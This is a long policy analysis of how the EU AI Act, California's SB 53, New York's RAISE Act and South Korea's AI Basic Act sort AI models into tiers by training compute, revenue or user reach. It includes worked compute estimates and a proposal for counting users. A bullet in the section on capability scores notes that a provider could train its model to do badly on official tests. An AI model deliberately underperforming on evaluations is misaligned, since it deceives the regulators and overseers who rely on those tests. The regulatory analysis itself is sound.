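In early December, as the last round of talks approached, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a federation of small technology companies, proposed defining "very large foundation models" by a combination of compute, end users and business users. Its paper, *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, followed the approach of the Digital Markets Act, the EU law on companies that control access to customers. The federation called the three thresholds "complementary" but gave no numbers and did not say whether a model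 had to meet all of them.

That omission matters because the tier is wide if passing one threshold is enough, but includes only a few models if they must pass all three. The federation seems to have wanted the narrower tier, since it sought to regulate only models that "dominate the market". It was less worried about dangerous capabilities than about large providers leaving the cost of compliance to the small firms that built on their models, and it wanted the large providers to undergo third-party assessment.

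The Stanford centre, in a proposal that appeared in the final days of the negotiations, wanted to sort models by demonstrated impact. Stanford CRFM proposed a generic tier with duties of disclosure, and a high-impact tier with outside audits, adversarial testing and reports of harm. It named seven quantities that could stand in for impact:

1. the number of customers who pay for the model;
2. the number of applications built on it;
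3. the number of high-risk AI systems built on it;
4. the total number of users of all those applications;
5. the total number of users of the high-risk systems;
6. the number of high-risk areas, such as education or employment, in which those systems operate;
7. the number of queries to the model.

Providers should already know the first quantity. For the third, fifth and sixth, the centre suggested using the public register that the Act would create for high-risk systems. If companies also had to declare which model each registered system was built on, anyone could count the systems that depended on that model. This would work for open models too, whose developers often cannot see who uses them. Measuring the other quantities would require cooperation between companies or active monitoring of the market.

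The centre set no threshold. It wanted the AI Office to choose one and have the power to change it quickly, partly because companies disclosed too little for anyone to know which models would exceed a given threshold. Bommasani had admitted in November that a model must be on the market for some time before it can have a demonstrated impact, which makes it hard to intervene during development. An unreleased frontier model would therefore have stayed in the generic tier. The delay matters less for harms that grow slowly with use, such as bias in hiring.

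### What survived

The final law kept three parts of the October plan: the presumption based on compute, the provider's chance to rebut it, and the authority's power to add models below the threshold. The negotiators removed reach as a separate route. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes how the 10,000 business users and the number of registered end-users instead became factors the Commission may consider when designating a model. The three governments got their codes, but only as a way to comply with binding duties.

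The negotiators also lowered the compute threshold tenfold, to 10^25 FLOP. After the political deal in December, Fortune (2023) reported that experts thought only GPT-4 would cross it automatically. The compute threshold now covered an existing model, while the number of business users was no longer enough to place a model in the higher tier.

This history may explain the puzzling words "or an impact" in Article 51. The November draft allowed the AI Office to add a model with "capabilities or impact equivalent to those of points a) and b)", where point (a) covered capabilities and point (b) reach. The negotiators deleted point (b) but left in the word "impact", which now has only the capability test to refer to. The sentence about reach in recital 111 closely resembles the deleted point.

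The drafting history gives some support to both sides in the dispute over reach. The legislators considered reach as a sufficient ground and removed it, which favours the capability reading. But they moved the business-user figure into the designation criteria instead of dropping it. That favours the reach reading and seems to be somewhat stronger evidence, but it supports only case-by-case designation. The draft already defined systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so the mismatch existed before the deletion.

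Annex XIII leaves out the number of high-risk systems built on a model, a criterion in both the October plan and the Stanford proposal. That is a pity, because this criterion would have come closest to covering the power-grid model.

### California and New York

American states have since built tiers without counting users. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was signed by Governor Gavin Newsom in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The act's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has two thresholds, one inside the other.

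A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning and other material changes by the developer. A company that has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, so a high-revenue company can't avoid this tier by using a small subsidiary.

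Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, covering details such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but has only 24 hours when people are in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments for each new frontier model, and normally report to the state every three months on risks from using their models internally.

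Revenue doesn't make a model more dangerous, and Bommasani's objection to company characteristics applies to some extent. But the law requires both compute and revenue, so a large company with a minor model doesn't qualify. The revenue threshold mainly identifies companies that can afford the extra work. The drawback is that a poorer company with an equally dangerous model need not publish a risk framework.

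SB 53 does not let developers rebut their classification or let regulators designate a model below the threshold. The legislature acknowledged that smaller developers, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future and that this might require another law. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will cover them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. A user threshold would do badly on the first criterion, because nobody knows before a model's release how popular it will be.

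The law's definition of risk also takes little account of how many people use a model. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping with a biological weapon, so a chatbot that slants its answers to millions of voters would not qualify.

New York's design is now almost the same as California's, but it began with a spending test. The original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed on 19 December 2025, covered companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities, if the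 compute cost more than $5 million. An amendment then replaced the spending test with California's revenue threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The legislature finished passing the amendment in March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026).

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds as SB 53, 10^26 operations and $500 million. It has no rule for distilled models, so a small model that had learned most of a frontier model's abilities might not be covered. That seems a real loss, since distillation is one of the clearest ways to get high capabilities with little compute.

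New York is stricter in other respects. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. They must also renew it at least every two years and pay a share of the supervising office's costs. That office must publish a list of the large developers that have filed, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). But the attorney general can seek the Act's main civil penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, only from large developers, which leaves much weaker means of enforcing smaller frontier developers' duties.

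### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, comes closer to using separate scales. Article 32 covers AI systems trained with a very large amount of compute. The enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and adds further criteria. The companies responsible must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry.

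Under Article 36, a foreign company without an address or office in South Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of several criteria in the decree. These include total revenue of 1 trillion won in the previous year, 10 billion won from AI services, and an average of a million users a day in South Korea during the last three months of that year.

Each duty suits the measurement that triggers it better than in the Spanish presidency's plan. A foreign company with a million Korean users a day should have someone the ministry can reach, whether or not its model is dangerous. But the duty is modest, and having that many users doesn't by itself require the company to examine how its product affects public debate.

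### One model under each design

Bommasani advised governments to test any proposed tiers by working out which companies would fall where. To see how much the designs differ, suppose a Canadian company without an office in South Korea trains a language model called Lark with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Its free chat app has 60 million registered end-users in the EU and 1.5 million daily users in South Korea. Lark has only 4,000 registered business users in the EU, and the company's revenue last year was $300 million.

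| Design | Where Lark falls | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Three-tier blueprint, September 2023 | Probably the top tier in 2023, perhaps lower today | Its compute is above the estimate for GPT-4, but the line was meant to move |
| Spanish presidency's plan, October 2023 | The app enters the "at scale" tier; the model's place is unclear | The app has more than 45 million end-users; the compute threshold had no number |
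| Compromise draft, 28 November 2023 | Ordinary tier, unless the AI Office designates it | It is below both 10^26 FLOP and 10,000 business users |
| Compute, end users and business users combined, December 2023 | In with "or", out with "and" (using the presidency's user figures) | It has enough end-users but too few business users |
| Demonstrated impact, December 2023 | Probably the high-impact tier | Its use is very wide, though the proposal set no threshold |
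| AI Act as adopted | Systemic-risk tier, unless the provider rebuts the presumption | It is above 10^25 FLOP |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Outside both laws | It is below 10^26 operations |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | No Article 32 safety duties, but the company needs a domestic representative | It is below 10^26 FLOP but has more than a million daily users |

Google's proposal is missing from the table because the result would depend on tests that did not yet exist.

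Lark's popularity does not affect its tier under the final AI Act. If the app lost nine-tenths of its users, it would leave the presidency's "at scale" tier, but its model's training compute would still be above 10^25 FLOP.

Suppose the company trains a successor with 2 × 10^26 FLOP while its revenue is still $300 million. In California, it becomes a frontier developer and must publish the short public report. If its revenue rises to $600 million the following year, it will need a full risk framework the year after that, even though the model has not changed.

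## Training compute as a threshold

Lark's tier under most of those designs depends on its training compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a figure that a developer has to estimate. The European Commission's guidelines allow estimates based on either the model's design or the training hardware.

### Counting from the model

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, comparing its prediction with the real token and adjusting its parameters. Making the prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out the adjustments takes about four more, so each token costs about six operations per parameter:

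training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the AI Act's threshold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, lists the same total and rates it as a high-precision estimate. Dividing the total by six times the number of parameters gives 15.6 trillion tokens again. These checks show only that the figures are consistent, because Epoch also worked from the size of the model and the amount of its training data.

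The formula leaves out the computation that relates the tokens in a text to one another, which grows with the length of the text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares the formula's result for Llama with a detailed calculation of 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP. The formula's result is about 6% lower. Most of Llama's training texts were about 8,000 tokens long, and a model trained mainly on much longer texts would need the detailed calculation.

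Some models send each token through only part of their network. If a model has 400 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for any one token, only the 40 billion go into the formula, and the compute estimate falls by 90%.

### Counting from the hardware

The other formula needs no information about the model:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve. For language models it is typically between 20% and 60%. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, they would have needed about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is plausible for a large training run. At 30%, they would have needed about 90 days.

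Erben and colleagues compared the two methods across 23 estimates and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The Commission lets providers choose either method if they judge the result accurate to within 30%. A provider that gets 8 × 10^24 FLOP from one method and 1.1 × 10^25 from the other therefore has a reason to choose the first, which is below the 10^25 threshold. Erben and colleagues had recommended that providers report both figures and that regulators use their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which here would be 9.4 × 10^24. Such close cases should be fairly rare, because the compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024.

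### What the Commission counts

As a general rule, the Commission wants providers to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Its guidelines apply the rule like this:

| Activity | Does its compute count? |
|---|---|
| Initial training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
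| Training models whose weights the developer merges into the new one | Yes |
| Training a "parent" model from which the new one learns by distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers during training | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Experiments that contribute only lessons for the developer's staff | No |

If a developer generates a hundred answers and trains its model on the ten best, it must count the compute used to generate all hundred. This makes a large difference in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. An extreme example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and the training on that move about 10^11, so counting only the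 training would miss more than 99% of the compute.

Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate most synthetic data, because a developer can reuse that data for other models, just like human-written text. But recital 111 includes synthetic data generation in the total, so the Commission had little room to agree. The Commission also counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, so a developer can't reduce its total by switching to shorter, less precise numbers, even though the same chips typically process them about twice as fast.

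The lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose, is based on eight models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters. Training them took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The smallest of the eight used more compute than the largest because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 3.3 trillion for the largest.

For modified models, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of the original model's training compute. It chose a relative figure because running the same new data through a larger model takes more operations. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. A company that neither knows nor can estimate the original compute uses a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 otherwise. If the original model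 was in the systemic-risk tier, the Commission presumes that the new one is too.

The Commission's threshold of a third of the original compute may be too high. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that fine-tuning produces a statistically significant improvement once it reaches 14.4% of the original compute, and proposes a 15% threshold for the American rules of the time. But the improvement was only about 2%, which is hardly enough to make a new model. The Commission's figure seems reasonable for general performance but less convincing for safety, since a small amount of fine-tuning can weaken a model's guardrails.

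### Does compute track capability?

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute as the best available way to pick out models for closer attention. They argue that it tracks capability, developers know it before release, outsiders can check it, and it spares small companies. Heim also co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study, which makes much the same case, so the two works are not independent support.

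The best evidence for the first premise is that, in data on 231 language models that Erben and colleagues reproduce, models trained with more compute were generally better at predicting the next token. Researchers call regularities of this kind scaling laws. But compute only weakly predicts a model's average performance across many practical tasks, and it is unreliable for any single task. A regulator mainly worried about one skill, such as finding software vulnerabilities, therefore learns rather little from a model's total training compute.

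**Algorithmic progress** weakens the link between compute and capability over time. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less compute, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 is probably more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2023. Erben and colleagues reply that companies have tended to use the savings to train larger models, so the models trained with the most compute are still usually the best. This supports using compute to identify models at the frontier, and the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the frontier. But the reply fails if the threshold is meant to catch every model that could help someone build a weapon, because models will gain that ability with less and less training compute.

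Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that **distillation**, in which a student model learns from an existing parent model, can save up to about nine-tenths of the training compute. At that rate, a student trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could match a model trained with 5 × 10^25. The Commission counts the compute used by the parent to generate private training data but not the compute used to train the parent, so the student could stay in the ordinary tier.

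If the parent is on the EU market, its provider at least has to assess the parent's risks. But a company might keep the parent for research and release only the student. The parent would then fall outside the Act's definition, unless the Commission regarded producing the student as a process essential to the company's services. Pistillo and Villalobos wanted regulators to adjust for the compute saved, in effect by multiplying the student's compute by up to ten. The Commission can also designate the student, but only if it notices the model.

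**Reinforcement learning and other later training** can improve a model far out of proportion to the compute they use. In 2024 Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, the long initial run on a large body of data. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and the most they knew of for a large model was 14%. Soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on later training. Erben and colleagues say they would probably not have expected this a year earlier.

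Counting the later training, as the Commission does, solves only part of the problem. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, and an extra 20% on the total does not reflect a gain that large. OpenAI's recent models may show this effect. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than its predecessor. Each earlier GPT model was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and if that pattern had continued, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP.

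**Compute at the time of use** does not count towards the total. A model may answer better if it works on a problem for longer or makes many attempts and picks the best. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute for each answer can usually replace about 99% of the training compute. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP might then match one trained with 5 × 10^26.

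Very few providers could afford a thousand times as much inference compute for every question from a hundred million people. A well-funded group trying to break into one bank's computers could afford it, since it needs only a few good answers. The objection is therefore strong for deliberate misuse but weak for mass use. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators take inference compute into account, but its total isn't fixed before release because the companies that build on a model often decide how long it runs on each task.

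Google objected in 2023 to the idea that compute indicates risk. *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* compares two models trained with the same compute, one from a developer that checks its data and tests for safety and one from a developer that does neither. Google pointed out that the first would be much safer. That is true, but the Act presumes capabilities from compute and treats safety work as something the provider must then do. The Commission therefore refuses to accept safeguards that a provider has added or plans to add as grounds for removing its model from the tier, because a company could otherwise escape the duty to reduce risks by promising to reduce them.

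Google argued more convincingly that larger models tend to be more capable only if the architecture, training method and data stay the same, and that in practice all three keep changing. It also warned that a compute threshold would miss small but dangerous models. Heim and Koessler largely agree. They call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, so they want to use it as an initial filter. Companies would have to examine models above the threshold and tell regulators about them, and the results would determine which safeguards are necessary.

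### Is it known before release?

A developer must reserve chips and electricity before a large training run, so it has to plan the run's total compute in advance. Erben and colleagues describe how its estimate improves as the run approaches. Three to twelve months before training, it knows roughly how large the model will be and how many chips it can get. Two to six weeks before, it runs small experiments to test the design. It can estimate the total with high confidence when it commits its chips to the main run, at most about two weeks before the start. Erben and colleagues recommend that it notify the Commission then.

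This works well for a single run with a clear beginning and end, but less well when a developer keeps improving a model for a year after release. The Commission treats everything the same provider does after pre-training starts as part of one model, so the provider must keep a running total of compute. A model released at 8 × 10^24 FLOP may enter the systemic-risk tier many months later, when people are already using it.

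Early notice also has limited value because the model does not exist yet. The Commission learns that a large model is coming but not what it will be able to do. A provider that contests the classification at that point has to rely on forecasts of benchmark results.

### Can outsiders check it?

Erben and colleagues suggest several ways to check a provider's figure without access to the model. A regulator could compare the results of the two formulas, estimate compute from electricity use, or ask the cloud company that rented out the chips how many the provider used and for how long. It could also look for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute.

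Cloud records would be hard to get. About three-quarters of the world's data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need voluntary cooperation or help from other governments. Some developers own their data centres, so there is no independent company to ask. Comparing formulas is easier, but it is better at exposing mistakes than fraud, because the provider supplies the inputs to both formulas.

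People without a regulator's powers are considerably worse at determining a model's training compute. When a company discloses too little, Epoch AI often infers the compute from the model's benchmark scores. In tests on models whose compute was known, these estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. They also can't be used as evidence that compute tracks capability, because the method assumes it does. Epoch gives no compute figure for eight of the 33 models on its list above 10^25 FLOP, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

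### Does it spare small developers?

Training compute costs money, so a high threshold mostly affects rich companies. A start-up that fine-tunes an existing model for a few thousand euros will use far less than 10^25 FLOP. This premise is probably the least controversial of the four, but it becomes less true every year if the threshold stays fixed. Heim and Koessler note that companies with fewer resources will cross the same threshold as chips and algorithms improve.

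Some developers with far less money than Google already appear to have crossed the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral, the French company that warned against regulation during the 2023 negotiations, used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train Mistral Large and 2.1 × 10^25 to train Mistral Large 2. Mistral isn't small for a European start-up, but its resources are well below Google's.

### Measuring capability directly

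The main alternative to compute is a capability score based on benchmarks, which Google preferred in 2023. The Joint Research Centre has published a study on the subject, *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, in the same collection as the study by Erben and colleagues.

A capability score combines the results of many tests into one number. For example, a regulator could put a model's results on tests of programming, mathematics, scientific knowledge and planning on a common scale and average them. The model would enter the upper tier if its average reached 90% of the average for the five best models. That threshold would rise as the best models improved, which fits the Act's definition better than a fixed number of operations. The regulator would also classify a distilled model in the same way as any other model with the same abilities.

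The disadvantages are mostly practical:

- The developer knows the score only after training.
- The result depends on how long the model may work and which tools it has, so the regulator would have to fix the test conditions.
- Tests wear out. Once all the leading models score close to 100%, a test can no longer separate them.
- An average can hide an exceptional ability, such as writing malware, behind ordinary results elsewhere.
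- A provider that wanted to stay in the lower tier could train its model to do badly on the official tests.

Companies like to advertise high scores, which may weaken their incentive to do badly on the official tests, but a provider could still publish excellent results on tests it chooses and submit a mediocre result on the official ones.

Heim and Koessler accept that capability evaluations and "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for improvements in algorithms, are better guides to risk than compute. But both are much harder to measure, and evaluations come too late to serve as an initial filter, so Heim and Koessler suggest adding evaluations to a compute threshold. The AI Act partly does this, since a provider can use actual or predicted benchmark results to contest its model's classification.

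### How many models cross the threshold

According to Pistillo and Villalobos, about 20 models appeared to exceed 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and no known model exceeded 10^26. By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10^25, and another 22 that it thought were below but could not rule out. Two had estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. The Claude estimate was speculative, with a probable range that began well below the threshold. The counts must be higher by December 2026. They also leave out models that companies never announced, and include different versions of the same underlying model only once.

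Forecasts vary a great deal. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses three scenarios, which differ in how much companies invest, how many notable models they release and how many of those use nearly as much compute as the largest training run.

| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | New models in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's compute |
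|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 | 3 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 | 11 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 | 56 |

In the median scenario, the total above 10^26 roughly doubles each year. A simple interpolation gives about 60 models at the start of 2028 and about 120 at the end. The last column describes a relative threshold, which moves with the largest training run. Its figures are an assumption that Epoch fed into its projections, based on past trends and staff judgement, so they are weaker evidence than a forecast. But they show why a relative threshold is attractive to a regulator with a limited budget, since the yearly number of models above it grows by only about 11% in the median scenario.

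Erben and colleagues projected how many models would meet a 10^25 FLOP threshold at dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Their projections range from 25 to 2,007 models, which is too wide a range for deciding how many inspectors to hire.

A relative threshold set at a tenth of Grok-3's training compute would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Of the 25 models with a numerical estimate on Epoch's 2025 list, six reach that level, including Grok-3 and one that was still in training. Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, both at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, do not. A single very large run by xAI would therefore have moved both models out of the tier without any change in what they could do.

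Erben and colleagues also point out that, under such a rule, a leading company could announce an enormous training run partly to raise the threshold and free its other models from the heavier duties. Basing the threshold on the general trend in frontier compute instead of the largest run would make this harder.

### The dispute over updating the number

By the summer of 2025, many people thought the 10^25 FLOP threshold was out of date, but they wanted to change it for different reasons. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany were pushing for a higher figure to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist prominent in AI safety, supported a revision together with a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already lets providers rebut the presumption,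 so the experts presumably wanted something clearer or easier to use.

Epoch's estimates show why France and Germany have an interest in a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which would exempt both Mistral models on the list. It would also exempt GPT-4 and almost every other model listed, so the change would not favour European companies in particular.

Erben and colleagues recommended the same increase for a different reason. They thought 10^25 covered too many older models that probably posed no systemic risk, and they wanted regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. They proposed reviewing the threshold twice a year, based on the number of models above it, recent gains in capability and improvements in algorithms. On Epoch's median forecast, about 30 models would exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027, so that threshold would already be too low to limit the group to 20.

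One practical argument for raising the threshold is that the AI Office has few staff to supervise the models above it. Its AI safety unit had only about 40 people in autumn 2026, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). If 60 models were in the tier, the unit would have fewer than one person per model, and those people also have to handle incident reports and information requests. However, limited staff might equally be a reason to hire more people.

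There are also reasonable arguments for lowering the threshold. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms put dangerous capabilities within reach of smaller training runs. On the other hand, regulators may learn that models of a certain size pose little risk, or society may get better at defending itself. Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because a lower one would also cover many old models. They prefer to deal with small but dangerous models in other ways.

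In July 2025 the Commission planned to brief the member states at a European AI Board meeting on 18 September, and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of digital law. Nine months later, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months. The European Parliament and Council postponed the duties for high-risk systems in July 2026 but did not change the threshold. The Commission's review appears to have produced no decision by early December 2026.

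The case for raising the threshold seems strong on the Act's own terms, because a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP is unlikely to be among the most advanced today. If the threshold had grown fourfold a year since the Act entered into force in August 2024, in line with the trend in training compute, it would now be about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The harm from the delay in raising it is limited because a provider can argue that its model is no longer near the frontier, and the Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. But the provider has to make that argument separately for each model.

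A higher threshold would also remove some models with very large audiences from the systemic-risk tier. Lark, which was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and has 60 million registered users in the EU, would return to the ordinary tier unless the Commission designated it.

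## The number of people who use a model as a threshold

To designate Lark for its number of users, the Commission would first have to decide what to count. Annex XIII of the European Union's AI Act, *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), sets a figure of 10,000 for business users but lists "the number of registered end-users" without one. The Commission could supply a figure by delegated act, but a figure such as 20 million users could mean 20 million accounts, 20 million people who used the model last month, or 20 million people who have ever seen its output.

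### What counts as a user

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a given model. A person interacts directly when they give the model an input and it responds, for example by typing a question, uploading a contract for analysis or asking for a picture. Reading an article that somebody else generated does not count as direct interaction.

Reach is easy to confuse with other quantities. Suppose a newspaper in Lyon pays for access to Lark's API. The newspaper is one API customer with three direct users, all journalists, who send the model 900 queries a month, and 500,000 people read the resulting articles. Only the number of readers would meet a threshold of 100,000.

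Registered users are people with an account. Their number includes people who signed up and never came back, and leaves out people who use a chatbot without an account. It rarely falls, because few people delete their accounts. Active users are people who used the service within a set period, usually a day, a week or a month. Annex XIII refers to registered users, which is probably the worse measure, since a model has no direct effect on people who have stopped using it.

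The published figures for ChatGPT show how far these counts can differ. In November 2026 an OpenAI executive said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly active users, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. A month later, DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reported just over 100 million paying users, about a twelfth of that total. The usage data in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) cover only individual plans, so they omit people who use ChatGPT through an employer's account. For the EU, Southern's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026) reported about 159.1 million average monthly users, but only for ChatGPT's search feature. All these figures count users of ChatGPT or part of it, not users of a particular GPT model.

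The number of queries measures how much people use a model, so it is the same whether a hundred people each ask one question or one person asks a hundred. The unit also needs a definition. OpenAI counts a "search" whenever a user's question triggers a web search, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), so a conversation of ten questions may contain ten searches or none.

### The Joint Research Centre study

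Röttger, Hovy, Nozza and Vanschoren made the most detailed proposal for measuring reach, in the study that the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published in October 2025. Their main concern was biases that matter only when very many people use the same model. They belonged to a pool of 15 outside experts, and the study carries a disclaimer that its contents do not necessarily reflect the Commission's position, so it is not evidence that the Commission plans a user threshold.

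They exclude people who only see a model's output. Social media feeds, spam filters and advertising pictures may all involve AI, so counting these people would put almost every internet user within reach of every major model. This is a good practical reason, but indirect exposure can still do harm. If four campaign workers use Lark to write a false story that two million people read, only the four workers count towards Lark's reach.

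The basic measure has two adjustable parts:

users of a model = people who send it more than N requests within time T

Röttger and colleagues suggest a month for T and leave N open. They want N to be higher than 1, so that the count leaves out people who merely try the model, but low enough to include casual users. The choice of N could decide a model's classification. Suppose 40 million people send Lark at least one request in March, 30 million send more than five and 12 million send more than fifty. Lark would pass a threshold of 20 million with N at 5, but not with N at 50.

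The measure does not account for what people ask, because Röttger and colleagues assume that the regulator cannot know the content of conversations. Six requests for pancake recipes therefore count as much as six questions about a party's tax policy.

When people use the model through a website or an app, the company running it would count registered users who send more than N requests. This count is fairly accurate, since most people have one account. If the service doesn't require registration, the company would count IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. Someone who uses a phone on the train and a laptop at home may then appear as two users, and all the students in a residence that shares one connection may appear as one.

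For an API, the study proposes counting the customers who make more than N requests to the model. Counting API keys, the codes programs use to identify themselves, would be worse because one customer can create many keys and keys are not specific to one model. Counting requests would also be worse, because one customer can make millions of them.

One API customer may be a researcher working alone or the maker of an app with millions of users. Röttger and colleagues therefore want app makers to report their own user numbers as well. They use "provider" for any company that makes a model available to people, including cloud companies and app makers that did not develop it. The AI Act defines "provider" more narrowly, so "host" is a clearer name for these companies.

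### Downloads and surveys

A regulator might prefer figures that do not depend on the hosts' cooperation. Anyone can look up how often developers have downloaded an open model from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, or how often people search for the model's name. Röttger and colleagues reject all such public figures because popularity does not show how many people use a model in a given month. Downloads can undercount users if a company downloads a model once and offers it to a million people, or overcount them if a thousand students download it and never open the file.

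Public usage figures also cannot show when a model has fallen back below a threshold, and they rarely separate the EU from the rest of the world. Download counts don't exist for closed models, and a company could easily inflate online mentions of its model.

The regulator can run surveys without the companies' help. However, the AI Act classifies models, and people seldom know which model they are using. Someone may remember using ChatGPT last week, but hardly anyone could say whether the answers came from gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the study's example of a specific model version. The regulator would also need large, representative samples across the member states, perhaps every month, which would be expensive.

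This is a strong argument against surveys as the main measure, though they could still help check the companies' figures. Röttger and colleagues accept that surveys might give reasonable estimates for a whole product or family of models. If a host reported two million users of its only chatbot and a survey suggested ten million, the regulator would know to examine that host's figure.

### Monthly reports and two thresholds

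Under the proposal, each host would send the regulator a standard table every month. It would have one line for each general-purpose model and columns for registered users, IP addresses and API users. The regulator would add up the figures for each model:

reach of a model in a month = the sum, over all hosts, of registered users + IP addresses + API users

Hosts would have to send the table only if they crossed a reporting threshold. The threshold would be based on the total number of people who use any general-purpose model through the host, so a small company would not have to separate its users by model to find out whether it must report. Röttger and colleagues prefer this to a test of revenue or staff, because a very small company can serve many people. They expect a figure in the thousands of users, which would require hundreds of hosts to report. A host that had crossed the threshold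 would keep reporting until it could show that it had fallen below it.

Once a model's total number of users across all hosts passed a separate trigger threshold, the regulator would treat the model's reach as relevant to its classification. The study suggests that this threshold might be in the millions.

Röttger and colleagues do not give an exact figure for either threshold, because there is very little public information on how many hosts there are or how many people each serves, and even less for the EU alone. They expect a few hosts to serve most users and many others to serve few each. If so, the regulator could set the reporting threshold to cover 90% of all use, or the hundred largest hosts, without missing much use. Legislators chose the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million monthly users for platforms and search engines, so it may not suit general-purpose AI models.

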